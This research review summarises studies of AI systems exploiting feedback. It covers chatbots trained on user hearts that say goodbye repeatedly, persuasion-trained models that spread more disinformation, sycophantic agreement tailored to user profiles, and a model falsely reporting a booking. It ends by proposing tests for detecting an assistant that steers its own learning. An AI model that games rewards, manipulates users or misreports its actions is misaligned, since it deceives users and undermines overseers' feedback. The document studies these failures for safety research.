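In an experiment at Meta, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples from conversations with the company's chatbot. It predicted user approval, measured by whether a user would add a heart, or "Love Reaction", to a reply. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only how much weight this prediction had alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

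| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one reply in a thousand received a heart to begin with, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is barely statistically significant.

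Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing.

The goodbyes exploit an error in the feedback because they imitate the end of a satisfying conversation without making the conversation satisfying. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and suggested that it contributed to greater engagement. The experiment can't show whether users found the cheerful replies more valuable or gave more hearts to equally helpful replies because of their tone.

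Meta trained the reward model on hearts from earlier conversations, so the new versions couldn't influence the evidence that shaped them. They could have if Meta had trained another reward model on the new versions' conversations and repeated the process.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed recommender system that learns from users' responses to its own recommendations. The report argues that these responses directly reflect real preferences and so reduce reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. In one online test, learning from users' responses raised time spent in the app by 0.299%, while learning from a reward model raised it by 0.269%.

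Learning from users removes the errors that a reward model adds, but it also lets the system influence the people who supply its next batch of evidence. If users spend more time in the app, the system may have met their preferences or changed them.

### Persuading an audience and choosing whom to ask

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The audience chose between two messages, and the researchers used two methods to train each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. Before and after training, they measured how often each model produced misrepresentation, populist rhetoric, disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour. The rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons.

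Some of the relative increases are large because the starting rates were low. The biggest was a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.66% of one model's posts to 4.79%. The other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with one method and 5.53% with the other. The gains in persuasion carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou checked, where participants preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

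A pitch that misdescribes a product resembles the false booking report, because the buyer's choice depends on a belief the model gave her. Populist rhetoric may only have pleased voters who already liked it, in which case the models exploited what their audience rewards. The counts of bad conduct don't measure how much each kind contributed to the models' success.

How much a system can exploit feedback depends on the source. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between a model's answers. They measured how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which uses paid workers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators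 from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

The datasets differ more when a user makes an invalid moral claim, with a difference of +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Developers choose the dataset, so the model isn't steering here. But a system that could choose which of these groups to consult could change what it learned about agreeing with people, just as the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

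Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that models change how much they agree depending on the user, without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before her message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A model that targets vulnerable users needs a similar ability to adapt to the user.

### Predictable changes in stated beliefs

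Other researchers have tested whether language models obey conservation of expected evidence when they revise ordinary beliefs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at how a model's stated confidence changes while it reasons. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning and assign a belief $b$ between 0 and 1 to successive steps, then fitted the equation

$$b_{\text{later}}-b_{\text{prior}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{prior}}+\epsilon$$

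The Martingale Score is the estimate of $\beta_1$, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the change that the earlier belief doesn't predict. If beliefs satisfy conservation, the score should be close to zero. A positive score means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 more per step, on average, than one that starts at 0.2.

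He et al. tested six models with three different prompts on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions, and 0.103 for the contested opinions, many of which concern values. Prompts that encouraged critical thinking lowered the average only slightly.

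The pattern was weaker when two copies of a model debated each other. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

These results show that models update badly. They don't show that models steer what they learn, because the study covered reasoning rather than the search for evidence, and the models couldn't choose whom or what to ask. A positive score could also have a fairly innocent cause, since a model that starts out too cautious will tend to become more confident in its first opinion as it thinks. Against this explanation, He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate in the set-ups where scores were further from zero.

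The score could also miss the kind of steering that the constraint forbids. If a model raised its credence in one utility function by 0.1 regardless of its starting value, that value wouldn't predict the size of the change, so $\beta_1$ would be zero and the whole shift would appear in $\beta_0$.

An earlier study, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), tested whether models satisfy the martingale property when they learn from examples in their prompts. It used artificial data in which the order of the observations carries no information. The study found that modern models violate the property, according to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which examines models' predictive distributions directly instead of sampling from them.

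*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revised their credences more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked models' beliefs during games and found that their updates moved further from the Bayesian standard as the interaction went on. In early rounds, the beliefs researchers inferred from the models' internals followed that standard more closely than the beliefs the models stated, so a test that relies on stated beliefs may understate how well a model updates.

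*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's probabilities for future events are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it is sure to lose. A model would need to pass such a test before researchers could use its stated probabilities to test the constraint. But even a perfectly coherent agent can steer its values, as the example of the child with the cookie shows.

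### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would need a system that reports credences in at least two utility functions and can choose how to gather evidence about them. None of these studies used a system that does both. For example, a travel assistant might have to find out whether a customer cares more about price or speed by asking one of two questions. The experimenters would assign the questions at random and record the assistant's credence that the customer cares more about price at the end of each conversation. If the average credence differed between the two questions by more than chance would explain, the assistant could change what it learned by choosing its question, so its learning process would be riggable.

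The experimenters would then let the assistant choose which question to ask, and vary which utility function was easier to score well on while keeping the customers and questions the same. The two questions should be equally informative in either case, so that an assistant choosing only by how much it would learn would have no reason to switch. If it kept switching to the question that favoured the easier function, it would be steering its feedback.

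Comparing averages could miss steering that affects only a few customers. Suppose the final credences have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the experimenters run 1,000 conversations with each question. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of about 0.018. If one question raised the credence by 0.5 for only 2% of customers, the average would rise by 0.01, which is too little to detect.

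Within that 2%, each question would have about 20 conversations and a standard error of about 0.13, so a shift of 0.5 would be detectable. The experimenters would therefore need to check groups of customers separately, in the spirit of the conditional constraint. They might not know which groups to check, since even a favourite colour can distinguish the users that a model learns to target.

Researchers could run a simpler test on language models that have no credences over utility functions. They would ask users to rate a conversation, tell them everything the model had done, and ask them to rate it again. A user who had praised the model after it falsely reported a booking would presumably lower her rating. If the gap between the two ratings grew over successive rounds of training, the training would be rewarding influence on what users believed. The test wouldn't detect a change in users'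 values, because their second ratings would reflect the new values too. Researchers could look for such a change by also showing the full record to similar people who had never talked to the model and asking for their ratings.
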